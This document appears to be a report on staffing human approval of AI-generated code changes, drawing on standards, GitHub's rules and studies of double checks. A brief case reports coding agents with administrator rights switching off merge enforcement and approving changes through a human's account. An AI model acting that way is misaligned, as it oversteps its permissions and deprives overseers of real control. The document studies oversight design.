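# How many qualified people an organization needs to keep human approval of AI-generated work meaningful

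## What an approval is for and why headcount matters

Human approval is a control that requires a person to accept AI-generated work, such as a contract or a medical letter, before it takes effect. Software is a well-documented case because programmers were approving one another's code long before AI systems wrote any. Many companies now use the same arrangement for AI-generated code, which comes in far larger quantities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that the number of code changes it merges per day has grown more than tenfold. Approving such changes takes people who know the software, and those people have limited hours, go on holiday and change jobs. The number of them an organization needs is separate from the number of approvals its rules require.

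### The path of a change

Suppose a company wants its billing program to handle a new tax rate. A developer, the requester, describes the task to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps. The agent reads the existing code, edits some files and submits a pull request, a proposal that shows the old and new lines together and that colleagues can comment on. Each such unit of work is one change. Automated tests then run the program on cases with known answers, though even this step may wait for a person. According to *Review output from Copilot*, guidance from the code-hosting company GitHub for its own agent, automated workflows do not start by default until someone has looked at the proposal and allowed them to run, because they can have access to secrets.

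The change then goes to an approver, a person whose recorded approval lets it take effect. GitHub advises reviewers of AI-written code to check the test results first, then whether the code solves the right problem and fits the project's design, and then readability and any outside packages the agent has added, some of which may not exist. It recommends bringing in teammates for complex or sensitive changes. The approver approves the change or asks for revisions. After approval, a person or a script merges the change into the main version of the code, and a release delivers that version to customers.

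*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the record left by one approval at a London startup, where Manji leads a three-person engineering team. An agent-assisted change of 922 lines received an approval on its final revision, passed the required test and merged 0.7 minutes later. The platform recorded the author, the approving account, the approved revision, the test result and the time of the merge. It did not record who had decided to approve, which was a real gap at this company because the agents worked through people's accounts.

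In the two weeks from 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch (excluding routine updates by a bot) had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account. Manji had made the decision in some of those cases and left it to the agents in others, but nobody recorded which. One startup's figure can't tell us how often this happens elsewhere, but it shows that every merge can have an approval without anyone knowing how much human judgement was involved. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which studied a much larger collection of pull requests, found that AI-generated ones frequently got no review, and that agents, alone or together with people, did most of the reviewing that took place.

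### What an approval should provide

The most obvious purpose of an approval is to catch faults. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. One interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved the immediate problem but would have damaged the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team realized this only after the change had gone in. Such faults can pass every test, and the interviewees thought reviewers needed to know the surrounding system to spot them.

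Requiring approval also helps prevent one careless or dishonest employee, or an intruder using that employee's account, from altering the product alone. This protection depends on how well credentials are separated. At Manji's company, before the rule was settled, agents with administrator rights had turned off enforcement for individual merges.

Approval is also about who answers for the result. Developers quoted in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected human review of AI-written code to continue partly because of legal exposure, and the paper points out that a tool cannot bear responsibility. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents wanted a clear statement of who owns an AI-written change before they would approve it. They also put more weight on independent reasoning about the change than on tests or explanations.

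The last purpose of approval is to help people understand software they did not write, so that someone can repair it when it breaks. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, asks how an engineer on call at two in the morning is to debug code that its own author cannot explain. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a theory built from practitioners' discussions, describes a loop in which pressure makes reviews shallower and shallow reviews leave people less able to review the next change. The evidence for this loss of ability is mixed so far. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 43% of developers agreed that review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code and 38% disagreed, a difference too small to mean much. If the loop is real, an organization that puts too little effort into approval now will also have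 fewer people able to approve work later.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost, and that human approval of agent-written code becomes a rubber stamp because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny costs too much. The paper proposes that an independent agent review changes and call on people only when it is uncertain or a change crosses a risk threshold. The rubber-stamp complaint fairly describes approval without enough time or knowledge, so it is partly an argument about staffing. The proposal would reduce the number of approvals but still require competent approvers, because the changes that reached a person would be the hard ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) takes a middle position, allowing agents to act unsupervised where an action is easy to undo and an independent check exists, but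 requiring a person's approval each time for code that handles logins or encryption.

### When an approval is meaningful

Ghanem gives a measurable indicator for each condition for effective review, and writes that anyone who cannot meet the conditions is "not oversight and should not be counted as such". The four conditions that matter most for staffing are that the approver is independent of the request, competent, given enough time, and able to refuse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a general framework for human oversight, lists similar requirements for overseers and adds willingness to step in.

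Independence is the simplest to check, at least in its basic form, which requires the requester and the approver to be different people. GitHub enforces this for its own agent by not counting the requester's approval. Independence can fail more subtly when the approver reads an AI reviewer's verdict before agreeing with it. Ghanem proposes that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that an auditor can count how often they did so.

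An approver is competent, and therefore qualified, if they understand the relevant part of the system well enough to notice a wrong change. Job titles are weak evidence of competence. Ghanem suggests planting known faults and counting how many a reviewer catches unaided.

An organization can check whether reviewers have enough time by comparing how long reviews take with how long a competent reviewer needs, and by monitoring the review queue. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41% of developers felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted.

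An approver's power to refuse depends on both technical and social conditions. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. But GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that a reviewer's request for changes does not block a merge unless the project has set up a rule to that effect. When one of Manji's engineers approved two changes on a stated condition, the platform recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged with the condition unmet. On the social side, a developer told Newman and colleagues that coworkers in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". If an agent is known to make mistakes and an approver never refuses its work, the approver is probably not reviewing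 it.

Independent approval takes at least two people. The time available to review each change depends on how many people share the queue, and the competence of the review depends on which of them are at work that day. Three older ideas address parts of this problem.

### The two-person rule, separation of duties and the bus factor

The two-person rule holds that a critical act needs two authorized people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *two-person control* adds that each must be capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures. This is harder to satisfy when AI writes the change. A developer who writes code by hand understands it, so the approver is the second qualified person. Someone who asks an agent to write the code may not understand it at all. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 24% of developers said that, at least half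 the time, they met authors who could not explain or justify a change. In such cases the approver is the only person able to judge the change, so the two-person requirement is not met.

Separation of duties is broader than the two-person rule, which NIST treats as one form of it, and requires less of each person. NIST's *SoD* entry states that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For instance, the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also prepare it. But dividing a task between two people does not by itself ensure that either can judge the other's part.

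The bus factor, or truck factor, measures a project's exposure to loss of knowledge as the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a bus before the project stalls. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Evtikhiev and colleagues, 2022) traces this definition to the software engineer James Coplien. The paper cites an analysis of 1,932 open-source projects in which 16% had lost all their key engineers, and other people had carried on the work in only 41% of those cases. Some of the abandoned projects may have outlived their use. The bus factor overstates how many departures an approval process can withstand. A project with two knowledgeable people has a bus factor of two, and after one leaves, the other can keep it running, but nobody is left who can independently approve that person's changes.

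### Four numbers

In an invented team of three, Ada and Ben understand the billing program and Cleo builds the website. Each change needs one approval from anyone except the requester, so on paper every change has two possible approvers. While Ben is on holiday, Ada asks an agent for a billing change, Cleo approves it, and the platform accepts her approval as it would have accepted Ben's. The duties are still separate, but the two-person rule has failed because Cleo cannot tell whether a billing change is correct. If Ben resigns instead, the problem lasts until a successor has learned the billing program, an interval known as the replacement time. The team could have Cleo make the requests and Ada approve them, which works as long as Ada is not dictating the requests.

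Four numbers describe this team, but the rule sets only the first, which is one approval per change. The second is the quorum, the smallest number of qualified people who must be available at once. It is two whenever Ada or Ben makes the request, since the requester's own approval does not count. The third is the roster, which is everyone qualified for the billing program, whether present or absent. It is also two, and covering a single absence would take three. The fourth is the number of funded posts, which has to be higher than three to maintain that roster. If a qualified approver stays for three years on average and replacement takes six months, each post lacks a qualified person for 6 months out of every 42. Keeping three qualified people on average then takes three and a half posts, or four in practice.

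| Number | What it counts | Needed for Ada's billing program |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per change | Recorded approvals before a merge | 1 |
| Quorum | Qualified people available at once | 2 |
| Roster | Qualified people, present or absent | 3 |
| Funded posts | Positions, including those without a qualified holder | 4 |

The durations are made up, and the table ignores workload, which can push every number but the first much higher. On Manji's real team, 185 of the 263 merges in those two weeks were changes that Manji's agents had opened and only the two engineers' accounts had approved. With one engineer on holiday and the same pace of work, the other would have faced about 18 such changes every working day.

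A team can run out of qualified approvers without noticing, because releases can continue. GitHub lets administrators merge a change that has no approval. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), since September 2026 they can also let GitHub's AI reviewer give an approval that counts toward the required number, though this option is off by default.

### Whether any law or standard sets the number

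Under the AI Act, the main European law on the subject, organizations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out this duty, gives no headcount and leaves organizations free to arrange their own resources. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the duty now starts on 2 December 2027, after a postponement that *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes. SOC 2, the audit for which Manji's company was preparing, calls for a firm to authorize, test and approve its changes in a controlled way, but Manji notes that it does not require review by two people.

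The closest thing to a minimum comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which runs a voluntary badge scheme for projects to certify themselves. The silver criteria require that a project be able to accept changes and release software within a week of losing any one person. The gold criteria, listed in OpenSSF's *BadgeApp*, require a bus factor of at least two, and someone other than the author must review at least half of all proposed changes before release. The bus factor applies to the project as a whole, so a large project can meet the requirement even if only one person understands the billing code.

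## Who counts as an approver

How many people a change needs depends on who counts as an approver. Under some two-person rules, a person counts only if they could spot a mistake in the task. Other rules require only an authorized account, and on GitHub that account can now belong to an AI reviewer.

### The nuclear two-person concept

The US military sets out in detail who counts when people work on nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) forbids anyone to work alone on a weapon or on certain critical components. Each member of the two-person team must:

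- hold a certificate from the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons
- know the safety and security requirements of the task
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure promptly
- have completed the Air Force's nuclear safety training
- have an assignment to the task in question

A second person in the room counts only if they meet all five conditions. Someone who falls short may enter to do a specific job if a complete two-person team escorts them, but they don't count toward the two. Two people with interim certificates can't form a team, and the guard at the entrance can't pair up with someone working inside. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, an older order, adds that each person, however expert, must be in a position to detect a wrong operation.

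The Air Force treats it as a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if they did nothing. A software company that adopted this standard would record a violation for every merge that one person could have pushed through alone, including harmless ones.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), as amended in 2021, keeps the central requirement that both people be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures. It also requires units to minimize the number of people involved, so extra bystanders are not a safeguard.

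Handling nuclear weapons is only partly comparable to reviewing software, because people who handle the weapons follow explicit written procedures, and a trained colleague can notice a departure from the next step. An agent's change to software has no such procedure to check against, so the approver has to work out what a correct change would look like. This makes the ability to detect a wrong change harder to acquire and to certify.

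### NIST's controls for computer systems

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalog of safeguards that organizations choose from. Control AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires two authorized people to approve an action before the system executes it. The organization decides which actions require this, and NIST tells it to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when safety depends on an immediate response.

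NIST also advises rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation requires more people than the rule itself. Two people make one pair, three make three and four make six. In the invented team from the previous section, only Ada and Ben understand the billing program, so they can take turns requesting and approving, but nobody else can rotate in.

AC-3(2) requires only that the two people be authorized. CM-5(4), a control for changes to a system, requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change. Both must have the expertise to determine whether it correctly implements a change the organization has already approved, and both are accountable for it. This is close to what makes an approver qualified, but it assumes that somebody approved the purpose of the change beforehand. When Ada types a request to an agent, she may be deciding the purpose on her own. Two reviewers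 could then confirm that the code does what she asked without considering whether she should have asked for it.

AC-5, separation of duties, requires organizations to identify which duties to keep apart and set access rights to match. For example, the security staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit. By the same reasoning, a developer who is subject to an approval rule shouldn't be able to switch it off. If Ada has administrator rights over the billing code, the team should move those rights to someone else. Cleo, who builds the website, could hold them, because the job takes no knowledge of billing. NIST left all three controls unchanged in its August 2025 update.

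### SLSA's two trusted persons

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a graded set of requirements that software producers can meet to show customers how they control their code. The *Source* requirements in version 1.2 cover changes to source code. At Level 4, the highest, at least two trusted persons must agree to any change before it enters a protected branch, such as the main version of a program.

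SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. Either the uploader and reviewer must be two different trusted persons, or two different trusted persons must review the change. The second option allows changes from someone without approval rights, such as a volunteer. The definition doesn't require knowledge of the code, so Cleo would be a trusted person for billing changes as soon as the company gave her approval rights.

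The agreement has to cover the final revision, so anything someone adds during the review needs review too. A reviewer can ask an agent for a correction in a comment, and the agent will add new code to the same pull request. Suppose Ada requested a change and Ben, before approving it, tells the agent to fix a rounding error. Ben is now in effect the requester of the fix. Ada is the only other person on the team who can judge it, but GitHub doesn't count her approval.

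Neither SLSA's list of roles nor its two-party rule covers a person who prompts an agent. If the organization treats that person as the uploader, one other reviewer is enough. If it treats the agent as the uploader, the change needs two human reviewers, because an agent is not a trusted person.

The lenient reading works fairly well against a dishonest insider, since Ada still can't get a malicious change into the program without deceiving or recruiting Ben. It is weaker against honest mistakes. Level 4 is also meant to make the code more likely to reflect what the organization intends, and a requester who hasn't read the code has agreed only to a description of it. The strict reading therefore makes more sense wherever requesters routinely pass along code they haven't read.

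Organizations can also exempt some automation from two-party review. SLSA calls this automation a trusted robot and requires that the organization authorize it for explicitly defined contexts and that no single person be able to influence its identity or code. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between projects and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating outside packages. A coding agent fits this definition poorly because its user's prompt largely determines what it writes, even if the user cannot alter the agent's own program. A company that exempted its coding agent anyway might still claim Level 4 even though nobody reviewed the agent's changes.

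### Two people under the EU AI Act

The AI Act generally leaves staffing to the organization, but Article 14(5) sets a minimum for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act specifies natural persons, so another AI system can't count as one of them.

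Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the two people may belong to different organizations and may include the person operating the system. Two people are therefore enough even when one of them ran the search. The operator still has to verify the match as a separate step, which nobody requires of a developer who sends an agent's code straight to a colleague.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Police forces are among the most likely users of such systems, so this exception could remove much of the rule's effect. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026 but was postponed to 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for Annex III uses. It covers what people do with a match, not who approves changes to the matching software.

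### GitHub's approval rules for Copilot

When GitHub's agent, Copilot, writes a change, approval from the person who requested it doesn't count toward the approvals a project requires. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the agent's saved edits name the requester as co-author. The requester is thus treated like a developer who wrote the code by hand and can't approve their own pull request.

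Without this exclusion, someone who asked an agent for a change could also approve it, because an agent with its own account would be listed as the author. Companies that connect other agents to their code should check whether their platform also excludes the requester. On GitHub, the rule applies only where a project requires approvals, and it excludes only the requester; it does not require other approvers to know anything about the work.

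GitHub lets administrators turn on approvals by Copilot, a feature in public preview since September 2026. They can do this for a whole organization or for particular projects, and limit the approvals to certain files. If someone adds code after Copilot has approved, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's. Copilot's approval also counts the same as a person's toward the required number, so a rule requiring one approval may involve no human approver, and a rule requiring two may involve only one.

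GitHub's *Application card* for its agents warns that Copilot may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and recommends careful human review as well. In August 2026, shortly before the approval option arrived, GitHub (2026) removed a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines on Copilot's reviews. It also extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests from Copilot's own agent in projects that request reviews automatically. The announcement of the approval option does not exclude those pull requests.

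An AI reviewer may also lack independence from the person whose change it reviews. According to GitHub, Copilot takes its review instructions from the version of the code under review, which lets developers try out new instructions before merging them. A requester could loosen those instructions in the same change that Copilot is reviewing. Administrators can prevent this by leaving the instruction files off the list of files that Copilot may approve. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a check that companies can add to GitHub, reads its approval policy from the project's default branch, so a proposed change can't rewrite the policy that applies to it. That policy can set where Claude may approve changes and how many people must approve changes to a given part of the code.

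### Counting the people behind each approval

Suppose every change to the billing program needs one approval from someone other than its author, and everyone at the company thinks of this as a two-person rule. They are right when Ada writes a change by hand and Ben approves it, because two people have worked on the change and both can judge it.

If Ada asks an agent to write the change instead, two people are still involved, but only Ben's role requires reading the code. The approval record is the same whether Ada studied the code closely or not at all.

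An agent can also start work without anyone asking at the time. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced this feature in June, with the example of an agent that looks for failing tests every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. According to *About Copilot automations*, GitHub attributes such a change to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve it. So if Ada set up the nightly job in June and Ben approves one of its fixes in December, the record names both, but Ada may not know that anything was broken, and only Ben has judged the change.

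Automations that respond to events can make approvers even harder to count. One can run whenever somebody files an issue, which is a written report of a fault or a request. Ben files an issue describing the billing change he wants, Ada's automation passes it to the agent, and GitHub attributes the pull request to Ada. The attribution rule bars Ada from approving it, but Ben can approve the change he requested, and it looks like the work of two people because Ada's name is on it. By default, automations ignore events from people without write access, but colleagues who have that access can still trigger them. Administrators can't check for such arrangements in advance because only an automation's creator can see it, though they can see the agent's sessions after it has run.

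If the company accepts Copilot's approval, Ada can request a change and merge it without involving a colleague or reading the code. When the change comes from her nightly automation and a script merges it, there may be no human involvement at all. Someone may still have to let the automated workflows run, but that person only decides whether they are safe, not whether the billing is right. The company can also configure Copilot's agent to skip this step.

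All the changes in the table have two accounts on the record.

| How the change came about | Accounts on the record | People who took part | People whose role required judging the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada writes it and Ben approves | Ada, Ben | 2 | 2 |
| Ada asks an agent and Ben approves | Ada, Ben | 2 | 1 |
| Ada's nightly automation starts an agent and Ben approves | Ada, Ben | 1 | 1 |
| Ada asks an agent and Copilot approves | Ada, Copilot | 1 | 0 |
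| Ada's nightly automation starts an agent and Copilot approves | Ada, Copilot | 0 | 0 |

### From the rule to the quorum

The quorum includes only qualified people, so its size depends on both the rule and who makes the request. If the rule requires one human approval, the quorum is two when Ada requests a billing change but one when Cleo does, because either Ada or Ben can approve Cleo's request. In general, the quorum is the number of human approvals required, plus one if the requester is qualified but can't approve.

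A real two-person rule requires two people who can judge the change. If Ada requests the change and studies the agent's code before Ben approves it, one recorded approval is enough. If the request comes from Cleo, who can't judge the code, Ada and Ben both have to approve. The quorum is two in either case, but this doesn't establish how many more faults a second judge would catch.

Under the strict reading of SLSA, a team can need three qualified people. The agent counts as the uploader, so two human reviewers have to approve, and on GitHub Ada can't be one of them for a change she requested. A team with only two qualified people could then properly meet Level 4 for changes Cleo requests, but not for changes that either of those two requests.

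| What the rule requires | Quorum if Cleo makes the request | Quorum if Ada makes the request |
|---|---|---|
| One human approval from someone else | 1 | 2 |
| Two people able to judge the change | 2 | 2 |
| Two human approvals from people other than the requester | 2 | 3 |

Accepting an AI approval does not lower any of these numbers. It allows a change to go through when the qualified people are missing.

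The person who creates an automation can't approve anything it produces for as long as it runs. If Ada creates all the billing automations, Ben is the only qualified person who can approve their changes, and those changes have to wait whenever he is away. Dividing the automations between Ada and Ben would still leave each one with only one eligible approver. GitHub lets anyone with write access create an automation, so the team could have Cleo set up the routine ones, such as the nightly test repair, whose instructions require little knowledge of billing. Either Ada or Ben could then approve the results.

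## What a second approver adds

Suppose Cleo, who can't judge billing code, asks an agent for a change to the billing program, and both Ada and Ben have to approve it. Each of them misses 30% of the faults in changes like this one. If Ada's misses are unrelated to Ben's, they will both miss 9% of faults (30% of 30%) and together catch 91%, compared with 70% for either alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) works through the same example and adds a third checker, who would raise the figure to 97.3%.

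Out of every hundred faults, Ben would catch 21 that Ada missed if he were independent of her. Real pairs rarely do this well, partly because colleagues tend to have the same blind spots. Ada and Ben learned the billing program together, and both read the agent's description of the change before they read the code, so a fault that got past Ada is more likely than most to get past Ben. The degree to which one checker's miss makes the next checker's miss more likely is called dependence. Ben may also read less carefully because he knows Ada has already approved the change, which psychologists call social loafing.

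### The THERP equations

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make mistakes in places such as nuclear control rooms. Since 1983, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) has given the field a standard way to account for dependence between tasks. The method starts with k, the chance that a person fails a task when nothing earlier affects them. An analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence, based on how closely two tasks are related and how near they are in time and place. Each level has an equation for the chance that the later task fails if the earlier one failed.

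THERP's equations cover successive tasks in general, but they work for two approvers if "failing" means missing a fault. The table applies them to Ada and Ben, with k set to 30%.

| Dependence | Chance that Ben misses a fault Ada missed | Result for k = 30% | Faults both miss | Extra faults Ben catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 30% | 9% | 21 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 33.5% | 10% | 20 |
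| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 40% | 12% | 18 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 65% | 19.5% | 10.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% | 0 |

In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) write all five equations as the same weighted average of k and 1, a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence. For the five levels, a is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100%.

When approvers each miss 30% of faults, low dependence hardly matters, but high dependence halves the number of extra faults Ben catches. High dependence increases the faults that get through by a larger factor when the approvers are better. If Ada and Ben each missed only 5%, two independent checks would let through 0.25% of faults, while two highly dependent checks would let through about 2.6%, or about ten times as many.

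Yang and Park point out that the weights never had a documented technical basis, and that the THERP handbook itself recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have nonetheless used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park have started to estimate *a* from experiments in which students operated a simulated nuclear plant. If *w* students fail an earlier action and *m* of them also fail a later one, then *a* = (*m* − *wk*)/(*w*(1 − *k*)). Their preliminary estimates for eight pairs of actions range from about 20% to 100%.

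These estimates are very rough. Each is based on 12 to 16 students, one or two of whom failed both actions. In one pair of actions, two students failed the earlier action and one of them also failed the later one, which gives an estimate of 50%. If the other student had failed the later action too, the estimate would have been 100%. All eight examples come from pairs in which at least one student failed both actions, so they leave out pairs that would have given an estimate of zero. Each student also performed both actions, whereas Ada and Ben are different people. The estimates are a reason to distrust the old weights, but not a basis for setting new ones for approvers.

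### Nurses' double checks in a randomized trial

Better evidence about two-person checks comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often has to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In a randomized simulation trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to give simulated doses that contained planted errors. In a two-hour session, each of the 41 pairs did some of the work with single checks and some with independent double checks, in which each nurse separately confirms details such as the drug and the dose. The researchers randomized the order and the sets of medicines.

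The nurses had 640 opportunities to detect an error across the 1,160 doses. They detected 77.7% of errors with double checks and 66.3% with single checks. Double-checking took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

If one nurse detects 66.3% of errors, two independent nurses should together detect about 89%. The real pairs achieved about half of that improvement. Putting the results into Yang and Park's formula gives a dependence of 49%, almost exactly THERP's level for high dependence.

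The close match is probably luck, because the calculation attributes the whole shortfall to dependence when some of it came from loafing. Westbrook (2026), who led the trial, reports in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. If that means each nurse in a pair caught about 60% of errors instead of 66%, two independent nurses would catch about 84%, and a dependence of about 25% would explain the rest of the shortfall. The distinction matters because giving the checkers different information reduces dependence but won't help much if the second one isn't trying.

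Double-checking helped only experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%, close to the 86% expected if the two checks were independent. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dependence between the two checks can't by itself make a pair worse than one person, so the drop must be due to chance or loafing. There were clear signs of loafing in this group, whose detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair.

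The less experienced nurses were also better at checking alone, so years of service don't reliably predict who will notice an error. Nobody has run the equivalent trial with approvers of AI-written code. If the pattern holds there, adding a junior colleague as a second approver could take more time without catching more errors, even when that colleague reviews well alone.

### Double checks on real wards

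The nurses in the trial knew they were supposed to check independently, and the simulation gave them time to do it. In a study published in 2021, observers instead followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to real patients at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and explained step by step how to do one, but only 36 (1%) got one. For another 92.5%, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, such as the name of the drug.

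These checks had no measurable benefit. Where policy required a double check, the researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses completed the check and 71 when they did not. The comparison is weaker than the large sample suggests, because nurses skipped or cut short the check for only 231 of those doses.

Results were better for the 1,577 doses where double-checking was optional. Nurses double-checked about a quarter of these doses, which had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. An observational study can't prove that the checks caused the difference, but the result would make sense if nurses asked for help when they were unsure. Less experienced nurses asked more often.

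The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time it took to find a nurse to do it. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours a day, or more than 16 eight-hour shifts.

Other hospital research is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses in a simulation identified more errors than single nurses but still missed many. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) found no difference in error rates or patient harm after a children's intensive care unit dropped most of its mandatory double checks.

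Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring routine double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. That goes further than the trial alone would justify, since double checks caught more errors there. The recommendation makes more sense for ordinary wards, where almost nobody checks independently. Nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward, and the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers. An organization that adds a second approval without adding people may therefore get the kind of check that had no effect in Sydney.

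Instead of adding a second approver, a team could give the first one more time. With high dependence, Ben's approval reduces missed faults from 30% to 19.5%. If Ada could reach 19.5% alone by reading for longer, the team wouldn't need Ben to catch mistakes. It might still need him to stop one dishonest person from acting alone, but these figures don't measure that benefit.

### Social loafing and the influence of an earlier verdict

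People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they do it in a group, an effect called social loafing. According to the research that Cymek reviews, loafing is worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is good at the task, and when one person's work duplicates another's. At least the last two conditions apply to someone who gives a second approval after Ada's careful review.

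Cymek's own experiments are the best evidence that loafing isn't inevitable. Volunteers searched noisy images for a rare target, as radiologists do with mammograms. People working alone found about 40% of the targets. Pairs who didn't see each other's marks found about 71%, slightly more than Cymek's prediction for two independent searchers. In another experiment, the second searcher saw marks that appeared to come from a highly reliable partner. These second searchers spent about a fifth less time per image than the first searchers, but when the marks stopped appearing, the teams still found 67% of the targets.

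The volunteers were strangers with only one task to do, which probably helped. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people had other work at the same time, and only those who saw a reliable partner's results cut their checking substantially. An approver with other work to do is closer to that situation.

Breast screening in England provides a much larger test of how seeing one expert's verdict affects another's. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed data from 1.1 million women. For a woman's first screening, when the first reader wanted further tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the verdict was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second asked for tests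 in 2.3% of cases whether or not the verdict was visible.

This is fairly good news for approvals, because Ada's approval is more like clearing a mammogram than flagging one. But we shouldn't expect the same discipline from every software team, since these readers examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year and giving a separate opinion is their job. A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite also found a bigger effect. Screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader worked blind and 76% otherwise.

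The English figures also show that a good first check leaves little for a second to find. First readers found 8,783 of the 9,656 cancers the whole process detected, so the second reader and the procedure for settling disagreements added about 10%. Neither number includes cancers that everyone missed.

### How many reviewers a code change needs

Most research on the number of code reviewers predates coding agents. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) covers 139 papers from 2019 or earlier. Case studies in that literature found that a review usually involved two reviewers. In another study, developers said that more active reviewers led to more comments. Neither finding shows that two reviewers catch many more faults than one, because common practice isn't necessarily best and many comments aren't about faults.

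The case for having at least one reviewer is stronger than the case for adding a second. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of research published up to November 2025, cites a finding that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. Even this is only a correlation, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

Good measurements are lacking, but a hypothetical example can show why the benefit of adding approvers might fall quickly. Suppose that nobody on the team would ever notice 17.6% of the faults in billing changes, perhaps because they involve a tax rule that nobody knows. Each approver also misses 15% of the remaining faults, independently of the others. One approver then misses 30% of all faults and two miss 19.5%, the same as under THERP's high dependence. A third would only bring the figure down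 to 17.9%, and no number of further approvers could get it below 17.6%, so the team would do better to find someone who knows the tax rule.

### AI as the second checker

A team short of people might use an AI reviewer as its second checker. Whether this adds much depends on when the human approver sees the AI's findings.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 professional developers. The researchers planted faults and weaknesses in programs of 75 to 528 lines, then compared 72 reviews done under three conditions. Developers started without a prior review, with a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), or with a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote the reviews for the third condition themselves but presented them as automatic.

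Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues when they reviewed from scratch, and the same when they started from ChatGPT's review, even though that review already contained 42% of the issues on average. Two independent checkers with those detection rates would together have found about 71%. The developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points and concentrated on the places it had flagged. They reported more issues in total than when they reviewed from scratch, but the additional ones were mostly minor, and the reviews took just as long.

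GPT-4 is now an old model, and current AI reviewers would find more issues. The complete review gives some idea of how a better AI reviewer would affect the result. Developers who received it usually reported all the planted issues, because they kept what was on the list. So a better AI reviewer improves the result, but the person reading its list isn't checking independently, and any issues the AI misses will probably get through.

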